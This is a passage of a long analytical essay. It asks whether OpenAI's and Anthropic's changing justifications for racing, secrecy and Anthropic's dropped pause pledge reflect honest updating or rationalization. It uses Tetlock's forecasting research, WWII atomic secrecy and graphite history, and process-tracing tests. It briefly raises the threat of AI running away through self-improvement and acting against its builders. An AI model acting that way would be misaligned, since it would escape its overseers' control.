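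Altman could answer that an overhang consists of idle hardware, so chips that companies use as soon as they are made don't add to it. This is consistent, but it gives up part of the original argument, that a shortage of computing power would keep the takeoff slow. New factories would give a suddenly better algorithm more hardware to run on. The chip plans are good evidence that the overhang wasn't Altman's main concern, but weaker evidence that he was lying, since he might have changed his mind or never noticed the conflict.

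Another participant pointed out that OpenAI had said it delayed releasing GPT-4, its next major model, to reduce acceleration. This counts against the idea that OpenAI took the fastest course whenever it could, but the delay is also odd if the company believed that short timelines are safest.

### An overhang argument that could fail

Ngo's last objection is that the overhang argument can't be disproved, because its defenders can always imagine a worse alternative history. If progress has been fast since 2023, they can say it would have been even more abrupt without the early start.

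Christiano's dollar figures suggest a version of the argument that could turn out to be wrong. Here, a company's headroom means the ratio of the most it could spend at short notice to what it already spends. In the example above, racing cuts headroom from 100 to 10, assuming the $100 billion limit stays the same. If early systems impress investors so much that the limit rises to $1 trillion, headroom returns to 100 and AGI is closer. Racing reduces headroom only if it raises the limit by a smaller proportion than it raises spending.

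In 2023, a defender could have turned this into a forecast by predicting that money and hardware would respond only weakly to AI's success, so spending would soon level off. It has not levelled off so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI made up 39% of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. Hardware was the most plausible remaining limit on later progress, yet he mentions that Situational Awareness, a fund he counts among AI safety people, invested $400 million to ease a shortage in chip production.

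Suppose someone who expected hardware to respond weakly gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 50% in 2026, and someone who expected AI's success to attract more hardware gave it 60%. If the companies carry out their plans, the Bayes factor is 3 against the overhang argument. That is larger than the factor from the quiet decade in the earlier example, but both probabilities are invented, and nobody is on record as having made the forecast in 2023.

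The spending figures are limited evidence. They include buildings and ordinary cloud services, and a dollar may buy fewer chips when demand is high. They also don't show how much of the spending OpenAI's early start caused, since other companies might have set off a boom later. A defender can also argue that headroom did fall, because companies now use their chips as fast as they can get them.

But that defence works only if the total stock of hardware doesn't matter. If AI could run away by improving its own software, a possibility that now worries Christiano, a larger stock would let more AIs do research at once. A defender of racing would have to say whether the aim was a small ratio or a small stock, since the boom may have produced a small ratio while making a small stock impossible.

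### From open to closed

OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 encouraged its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. By March 2023 the company wouldn't disclose GPT-4's size. In between, it gave several reasons for becoming less open.

| Date | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI promises to share its research | AI should benefit everyone |
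| January 2016 (private) | Sutskever proposes becoming less open as AI gets closer | In a fast takeoff, openness would help unscrupulous people build unsafe AI |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter forecasts less publishing | Safety and security |
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model | Misuse, such as mass-produced fake news |
| June 2020 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it | Revenue, the cost of running the model, control over misuse |
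| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's size and training method | Competition and safety |

In the same email, Sutskever explained that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, and that the company didn't have to share the science. He still thought it should share everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup." So within a month of the launch, at least two founders privately accepted that openness was temporary and partly a way to attract staff, while the public announcement mentioned neither point.

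OpenAI has since described the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2023, according to passages that commenters quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Altman wrote that the company had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness" and had moved from the idea of releasing everything to finding safe ways to share access and benefits. In 2024, when OpenAI published Sutskever's email to show that Musk had agreed, it presented the change as the plan all along. If the founders had always planned to close, they didn't later discover that openness was a mistake. They may have disagreed among themselves, since Brockman was still defending openness two months after Sutskever wrote his email.

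The reasons also became more commercial. Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk left the board in February 2018 after proposing to merge OpenAI with Tesla to compete with Google, and that a year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and received its first $1 billion from Microsoft. The three withholding decisions in the table came at around the same time or later. In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a more salient reason than safety for secrecy about GPT-4, though he expected that to change.

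If OpenAI withheld details of its models mainly because of danger, it would publish old details once rivals had matched a model, since they would no longer add much risk, and it would share safety results freely. If competition were the main reason, it would publish when that helped its position. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an open model, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August, OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run. The timing suggests competition, although OpenAI could also say that rivals' open models had made its own releases less dangerous.

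Musk's lawsuit did not settle what OpenAI had promised. Musk, who had put in $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure.

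Because of legal deadlines, the case depended on when the harm had occurred. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk's claims failed if it had occurred before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. He had complained publicly as early as September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. After the verdict, he called it a technicality and promised to appeal. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Each side accused the other of changing its reasons, and the court never had to decide which was right. The case brought the founders' emails into the open, but both parties chose which ones to publicise.

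### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic's early restraint is harder to trace because the company never made a clear written promise. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is an interested party's account of the decision that commenters on Ngo's essay wanted to confirm.

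Some people understood the commitment to be stronger. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it outperformed its rivals on most of the common tests. Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen then said that private conversations with Amodei had given them the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier with its releases. The release contradicted that impression but not the published words, since a company can dislike speeding up progress and still release a slightly better model than its rivals.

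Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's employees and the alignment community could have responded when he abandoned it. No Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the change, which Ngo takes as a sign that people gradually got used to it. The lack of resignations could also mean that few employees ever thought there was a promise to break. Ngo also observes that Anthropic's staff now give many reasons for their work, including promoting alignment, beating OpenAI and beating China, so a setback to one aim needn't count against the company.

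Anthropic publicly stated in advance under what condition it would pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be and set precautions for each. Anthropic pledged to stop training more powerful models if its models improved faster than it could put those precautions in place.

From the start, Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

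In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone, and that commitments binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and that the government action it had hoped to encourage had been slow. It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

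Critics thought the promise had disappeared just as it might have begun to matter. Chris Painter of METR, formerly ARC Evals, told Time that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition also means that keeping the promise would require little sacrifice. Leading laboratories have usually been close behind one another, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, and when it does, a pause would do it the least harm.

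Kaplan's argument is a replaceability argument and may be correct. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic's best defence is that it had expected rivals and governments to adopt similar rules. It said in 2023 that it hoped to start a competition over safety, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year. However, the original policy didn't make the pledge conditional on others adopting similar rules. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in 2026, after dropping the pledge, so its written commitments don't reliably predict its conduct.

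### Almost right, or only early

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics. Before some of the events, he asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. From these answers he could calculate a Bayes factor for each outcome, and so how much each expert should change their mind. Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required.

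Experts whose forecasts failed often explained why the failure didn't count. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that only the timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. Some said they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it.

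Any of these can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts who had been right seldom said they had almost been wrong. A forecaster who thinks near misses are common should find them among their successes too.

People can use each of these defences in arguments about AI. A believer in fast takeoff can say that the jump is still coming, and someone who expected AGI by now can say that it is only a few years late. Someone who supported racing can say that the feared overhang would have caused disaster if things had gone slightly differently. Someone who kept harmless research secret can say that it was better to be too cautious than too open. A critic who predicted that OpenAI would cause a catastrophe can also say that only the timing was off.

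A forecast that comes true late still loses credit for the delay. Suppose one person gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2025 and another gave it 20%. AGI did not arrive by then, which favours the second forecast by 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7 to 1. If AGI arrives in 2028, that new evidence may favour the first person, but the earlier evidence will still count against them. Someone who says that only the timing was off is often counting the later evidence and ignoring the earlier evidence.

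### Telling updating from rationalization

Four tests help distinguish people who honestly changed their minds from people who found a new excuse. None is decisive alone, and an honest person can fail one by accident.

One test is whether people said beforehand what would change their position. OpenAI passes in part for its move to secrecy, since Sutskever stated a condition in 2016 and the Charter publicly forecast less publishing in 2018. Anthropic passes in part because its 2024 revision mentioned competitors with weaker safeguards. The overhang argument fails because nobody said how fast hardware would have to grow before it stopped applying. A vague condition is little better than none. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, but didn't say how anyone would know. Astral Codex Ten's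 *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the essay to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

In its Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious and came close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a project was safety-conscious enough, so it could avoid the commitment by deciding that none was.

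It also matters whether conduct changed along with the reason. Someone who abandons a reason usually acts differently afterwards, since different reasons rarely recommend exactly the same action. OpenAI's secrecy passes this test because the company did publish less. Its racing looks worse, because it kept building more powerful models as the reason shifted from Google to the overhang, and Altman then sought more chips, which the overhang argument would have discouraged. The test can be unfair to people who had several good reasons from the start, because losing one wouldn't change what they should do.

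A new reason should also predict something that the old one didn't. Anthropic's current position does, since it implies that the company will pause if it gains a large lead and faces serious danger. If the company carries on under those conditions, the February 2026 explanation will look false. "We need to be at the frontier to influence it" predicts much less, because a company can describe almost any result as influence.

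A final test is whom the change benefits. Suppose that honest changes of mind benefit the person making them half the time, and rationalizations do so 95% of the time. One beneficial change then gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of rationalization, and three independent ones give about 6.9. The changes on racing, secrecy and pausing all favoured the company's business. But they aren't independent, because stronger competition could have led honest people to make all three. Critics also picked out these cases, and the record includes changes that worked against companies' business interests, such as the delay to GPT-4. The true factor is therefore well below 6.9.

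Admissions are more convincing when they hurt the speaker. Ngo writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once strongly downvoted a post calling for more criticism of AI companies, which he attributes to fear of alienating OpenAI. Neither admission flatters him, though Kulveit pointed out that some of the attention Ngo now gets comes from having worked there. Ngo wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when one proves false. He credits Christiano with at least writing a retrospective on RLHF, but finds its arguments defensive. Christiano wrote that he still stood behind the basic justification for his work. An honest person would write that if the reasons had held up, but Tetlock's experts also tended to say it when their reasons had not.

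## A test case from history: atomic secrecy and the race for the bomb

Tetlock could score his experts because the events they forecast either happened or didn't. Nobody can score the AI bets that way yet, but physicists made two similar bets around the Second World War, and their German rivals' records later became available. Some physicists withheld results to keep them from Nazi Germany, and many then raced to build an atomic bomb first. After the German surrender, an American intelligence mission called Alsos saved 394 reports by German nuclear scientists. Much of the German data stayed classified until the 1970s, and researchers are still drawing new conclusions from it.

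### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worked out in the 1930s how a nuclear chain reaction might happen. If an atom struck by one neutron (a particle found in atomic nuclei) released two, each could strike another atom, and the energy would multiply. In December 1938 scientists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. When the news reached Szilard in New York a month later, he wanted physicists to restrict what they published until they knew whether fission could make a bomb.

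*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

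In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might send a cable asking for restraint in publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the discovery that fission releases neutrons.

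The more important number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Columbia was already holding back its papers, and a group in Washington and leading British physicists had promised to cooperate or soon would. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then that he would publish.

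The French had several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, since neither Fermi nor any leading American had signed it. His team expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. They doubted that everyone would honour the pact, and feared they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. They had probably also seen a news report that wrongly credited an American group with announcing their result first.

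The French feared being overtaken because they mistakenly thought laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment, which made theirs a replaceability argument. Weart found only one other laboratory doing it, at Columbia, and it was waiting for their answer. Fermi had argued in turn that Columbia had no reason to hold back once the French had published. Each group's restraint depended on the other's, and neither knew enough about what the other would do.

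On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government. In Germany, it led Georg Joos to write to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office. Official research began in both countries. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort to keep such results secret came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. Success would probably have gained only time, because fission was a German discovery and Joliot-Curie had good reason to think that German physicists already understood its importance.

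American physicists tried again in 1940, without government involvement, and did better. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor could make a new element that would itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so that physicists who held back would still get credit.

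### The graphite measurements

The most disputed of the withheld results concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which was plentiful, and heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, and lower is better for a moderator.

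In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured pure carbon's neutron absorption at about 3 millibarns, low enough that a graphite reactor looked possible. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but agreed after a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. Nine months later in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested Siemens graphite and concluded that carbon was hardly usable. Germany concentrated on heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

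In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and reached a different conclusion.

| Measurement or estimate | Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's estimate, 1939 | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 (withheld) | Pure carbon | 3.0 |
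| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Siemens graphite | 9.2 |
| Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | Pure carbon | 7.5 |
| Modern recalculation | Siemens graphite | 7.7 |
| Modern recalculation | Pure carbon | 3.2 |

The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a carbon reactor would stop working at 7.8 millibarns. The Siemens graphite was over this limit by Bothe's figure and just under it by the modern one.

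Bothe and Jensen made their mistake when they tried to separate the carbon's absorption from that of the impurities. They burned a sample of the graphite and measured the ash, which absorbed too little to explain the result, so they blamed the carbon. But the graphite contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron escapes as a gas when graphite burns. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that this trace adds 0.000007 × 619,000 ≈ 4.3 millibarns, more than the carbon. Fermi burned graphite the same month and also found less boron than he expected. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, a company that had tested the graphite for him, thought any loss would be small.

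After the war, Heisenberg, who led much of the German reactor work, blamed Bothe for leaving air between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues reject this because even 1% air would have raised the absorption to about 17.7 millibarns. The historian Mark Walker had already warned against accepting Heisenberg's claims uncritically.

The German reports also show that the army knew about the boron. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, suggested in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result. In a February 1942 review, the army's weapons office accepted that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had measured, but called it "practically impossible" to make carbon any purer. According to the review, German industry could make heavy water economically, using waste energy from existing plants. On this reading, the army chose heavy water because of cost and materials, and Bothe's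 error made little difference.

America's experience supports this reading. Knowing the secret number did not give Fermi and Szilard a working reactor. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, a lack of materials was still delaying their intermediate experiment with uranium and carbon in February 1941. Szilard wrote that month that heavy water and beryllium looked more promising than graphite. An unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, from one company in Pennsylvania then made graphite workable. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and publishing the number would not have restored them.

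However, the same documents are also consistent with Weart's reading. Bothe wrongly told the army that even pure carbon would hardly work, and Fermi's number would have contradicted him. Joos had found in 1940 that charred sugar contained almost no boron, and he proposed having a factory make a few kilograms for testing. Making hundreds of tons that way would have been far too expensive, but a physicist who knew that pure carbon worked would have had more reason to look for another source. In 1947 a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that his factory could have supplied purer graphite if anyone had asked, though he may have been thinking of purification by heat, which doesn't remove boron.

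The danger of publishing Fermi's number depended heavily on whether Germany could make pure graphite, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose publication had a 50% chance of turning Germany to graphite, and a German reactor had a 10% chance of affecting the war. If Germany had a 50% chance of making graphite pure enough, publication had a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% chance of affecting the war. If Germany had only a 2% chance of making it, the chance of affecting the war falls to 0.1%. German records suggest the lower figure is closer. But Pegram couldn't have known much about German coke in 1940, and the sacrifice he asked for was small, so the secrecy was prudent either way, even if it probably achieved little.

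Secrecy also hindered research, including in Germany. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's findings. If he had, and had also used a better published value for how carbon scatters neutrons, he could have calculated about 5 millibarns for pure carbon, almost exactly the figure the Americans were using by 1942. British reactor researchers regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and Weart thinks Fermi's number could have changed their approach.

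### Racing a rival that had slowed down

Fear of Germany drove the American race. In a letter arranged by Szilard and dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germans might be working on a nuclear weapon. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), the Americans mainly described their programme up to 1942 as catching up with Germany.

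That was a reasonable fear in 1941. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, Heisenberg was still in Germany, and since April 1940 Germany had controlled the Norwegian plant that produced all of Europe's heavy water. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had calculated that separating enough of the rare type of uranium for a bomb was feasible. Nobody in London or Washington had good evidence that the Germans were failing.

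Suppose there was a 10% chance that Germany would get a bomb before the war ended, and that an American bomb would have prevented half of the resulting loss, mainly through deterrence. By the earlier test of prudence, the project was worth starting if the loss was more than 1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 times the project's cost. The loss from a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons could easily be that large, even if the cost includes a generous allowance for what the bomb might do in other hands after the war. If the chance of a German bomb fell to 0.1%, the loss would have to be more than 2,000 times the cost.

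The chance of a German bomb did fall, but the Allies were slow to learn of it. After failing to take Moscow in December 1941, the German army wanted only projects that would help it soon, and in early 1942 it passed its nuclear work to the civilian education ministry. The United States set up the Manhattan District, the organisation that built the bomb, several months later, so the German project had already lost military priority when the American effort became large. The Allies got convincing evidence of this only in November 1944, when Alsos captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg.

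The German records and surviving materials have since shown how far Germany got. In April 1945 Heisenberg's group hung 664 uranium cubes in a tank of heavy water in the village of Haigerloch. He wrote in 1947 that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough for a self-sustaining reaction. Park and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a computer model, which closely reproduced the neutron multiplication that Heisenberg had measured. They found that each generation of neutrons would have been only 94% as large as the one before. For a self-sustaining reaction, he would have needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, and they estimate that Germany didn't have enough of either. Using his graphite in place of heavy water wouldn't have worked. Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942.

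This calculation settles whether Germany was about to build a bomb, but not what Germany could have done with different priorities, because it covers only the materials that a low-priority programme had collected by 1945. It doesn't show how much uranium or pure graphite Germany would have found if its army had treated the problem as urgent for three years, or what the rest of the war effort would have lost as a result.

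The Manhattan Project continued after its main reason had gone, because its supporters had other reasons to continue. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay by Joseph Rotblat, describes this from the inside. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He recalls that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By then Rotblat also suspected that Germany couldn't be close to a bomb, since the Americans were taking so long. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said that he stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. Once he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

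Rotblat says that many colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. The reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. The first atomic bombs fell on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

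This is one man's memory after forty years. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with parts of it. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, but no less noble. Records from the time couldn't have given his reason anyway, because security officers forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. They had accused him of being a spy and kept the ban even after admitting that the case was worthless. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

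His departure still shows that starting the race and continuing it were separate decisions, though people often judge them as one. Starting in 1941 was prudent given what the Allies knew. Continuing after November 1944 needed a different justification, such as the war with Japan or rivalry with the Soviet Union, because the fear of a German bomb that had persuaded Rotblat to join no longer justified the work. The Allies might also have looked for evidence about the German program sooner, since Alsos began work only in late 1943. A defender can answer that nobody could have trusted a report of German failure while Germany still controlled its laboratories.

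### What writers on AI have taken from it

In 2015, three years before it made most of its research private, MIRI published a study of Szilard by Katja Grace. MIRI wanted to check the story that he had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and to see whether it held lessons for AI. The summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015) supports only part of the story.

Grace credits Szilard with important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She is less impressed by his secret patent of 1934. It isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, and the patent did neither. She asked the historian Alex Wellerstein about this, since a patent usually makes an idea more public (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Szilard's later secrecy was more successful,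 and she thinks his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". But she says this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

More surprisingly, Grace finds no sign that the uranium committee Roosevelt set up because of Einstein's letter caused the later acceleration of the bomb effort. Popular histories, including one in Physics World, trace the Manhattan Project back to that letter. If she is right, Szilard may have had less influence on the race he is famous for starting than on the secrecy that preceded it. MIRI noted that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions. The German graphite research published since then fits her doubts about how much secrecy achieved.

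AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, looked for past efforts to avert unfamiliar risks well in advance and used Szilard's patent as an example. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who worked on risks to humanity's survival, drew lessons for AI from the bomb's whole development (Ord 2022). He warned readers to treat this history as another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, "not as a map". He also pointed out that a technology's development depends partly on chance and might go differently a second time.

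The comparison is weakest on what winning the race would achieve. Szilard and Rotblat feared a bomb in Hitler's hands. An American bomb was a sensible response because its owners decided when to use it, and so could use it to deter him. People who fear loss of control over AI think a powerful system might act against whoever builds it, even the most careful competitor, so building it first would not by itself remove that danger.

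Secrecy also had a better chance of working in 1939 than it does in AI today. Only two laboratories could publish the decisive neutron count, and a few journal editors handled nearly all the important papers. Thousands of people now work on advanced AI, they move between companies, and anyone can put a paper online. The bomb's secrets also included single numbers that a physicist could recognise as dangerous, but Soares expected MIRI to need years to find out which of its ideas were dangerous.

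The graphite dispute may be more useful to people thinking about AI than the story of Szilard's foresight. A shortage of pure graphite probably held Germany back more than the missing measurement did. By analogy, this suggests that limits on computer chips could slow a rival more than unpublished papers would. One case from a wartime economy can't establish that, and AI researchers have sometimes responded to chip shortages by finding methods that need less computing power, whereas wartime Germany had no way to remove boron from graphite on an industrial scale.

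## Evidence that still separates the views

Historians could test the stories about wartime graphite because the German reports eventually became public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's files are mostly closed, so people judging the AI bets have to rely on public events, a few court documents and journalists' interviews. An observation from these sources is useful if it should have surprised one side much more than the other, and much of the material doesn't meet that test. For example, critics and defenders both expected AI to keep improving, so its improvement has a Bayes factor near 1.

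### Strong and weak clues

Political scientists who study single events, such as the outbreak of a war, face the same problem. Many of them use process tracing, which means searching a case for the traces each explanation should have left. Stephen Van Evera described four tests for this in 1997. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, David Collier (2011) sorted them by whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. He taught the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog stays quiet on the night a racehorse disappears. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, an inference that works only because dogs usually bark at strangers.

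A "straw in the wind" is a clue that slightly favours one view. An AI company's large safety team is an example, because a company that feared its own technology would have one, but so would a company that only wanted to reassure customers and regulators.

Failing a hoop test nearly rules out a hypothesis, but passing does little to confirm it. If a board seat gave safety-minded people real influence over OpenAI, its directors should have heard about major launches in advance. Toner, then a director, says she learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. This counts against the hypothesis, but less than it first appears to, because OpenAI's own staff didn't expect the launch to be a major one.

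A smoking gun nearly confirms a hypothesis, but its absence barely weakens it. For the claim that competition makes laboratories hurry, a smoking gun would be a message in which an executive orders staff to launch early because a rival is about to launch. Executives often give such orders aloud, so the lack of a message would be only weak evidence against the claim.

A doubly decisive test settles the question whichever way it turns out. The nearest example for AI is a board that dismisses a chief executive whom the staff and investors want to keep. The dismissal should last if the board's legal power is real and be reversed if that power exists only on paper.

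Invented probabilities show how differently the tests behave.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Bayes factor if the clue appears | Bayes factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 for | 1.5 against |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 for | 10 against |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 for | 1.2 against |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 for | 20 against |

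Collier warned against applying the four categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommended newer Bayesian versions in which a clue can have any strength. He also accepted that rival explanations can both be true. For example, OpenAI might have both trained many good safety researchers and sped up a dangerous race, in which case evidence for one claim isn't evidence against the other.

The method still requires counterfactuals, as the political scientist Keith Dowding points out. For example, to say that an order to launch early made a difference, someone has to estimate when the launch would have happened without it.

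### What people wrote in 2017

Predictions made before the result was known are free of hindsight, and the 2017 grant to OpenAI prompted several. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant that March. In April, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, by Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, argued that OpenAI would harm the cause its founders cared about.

His argument about racing began with DeepMind, which he thought had a comfortable lead. A laboratory with a large lead can stop to check its work before doing something dangerous. It loses that freedom when it has a close competitor, even a careful one, because each side trusts itself more than the other and may skip safety steps to finish first. He thought this danger arose mainly in a fast takeoff, when there would be only one chance to get safety right. He also thought OpenAI would help less careful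 groups by publishing its results.

All this assumed that OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, which Hoffman thought less likely than not. If it didn't, he expected OpenAI to do harm in another way, by presenting ordinary AI research as a path to safe superintelligence and so drawing money, talent and public attention away from groups such as MIRI. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to MIRI and three similar organisations combined, and it would also take a good deal of Karnofsky's time.

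Some people thought $30 million was a low price for a board seat at an organisation with $1 billion in pledges. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, saw the low price as the problem. He argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely the foundation's public support. If the money did matter, the foundation was enlarging an organisation that he thought increased the risk. Commenters suggested other explanations, such as that OpenAI might not yet have received much of the pledged money, or that the grant might have been a three-year trial. One asked why a company with famous founders and all the talent it wanted would need anyone's endorsement.

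The table sets some of these claims beside later events.

| Who made the claim | Claim in spring 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | A strong OpenAI will make laboratories hurry | Laboratories have hurried, though the best-documented case involves Anthropic |
| Hoffman | OpenAI's and DeepMind's research probably won't lead to superintelligence | Unresolved, but their methods led to today's most capable systems |
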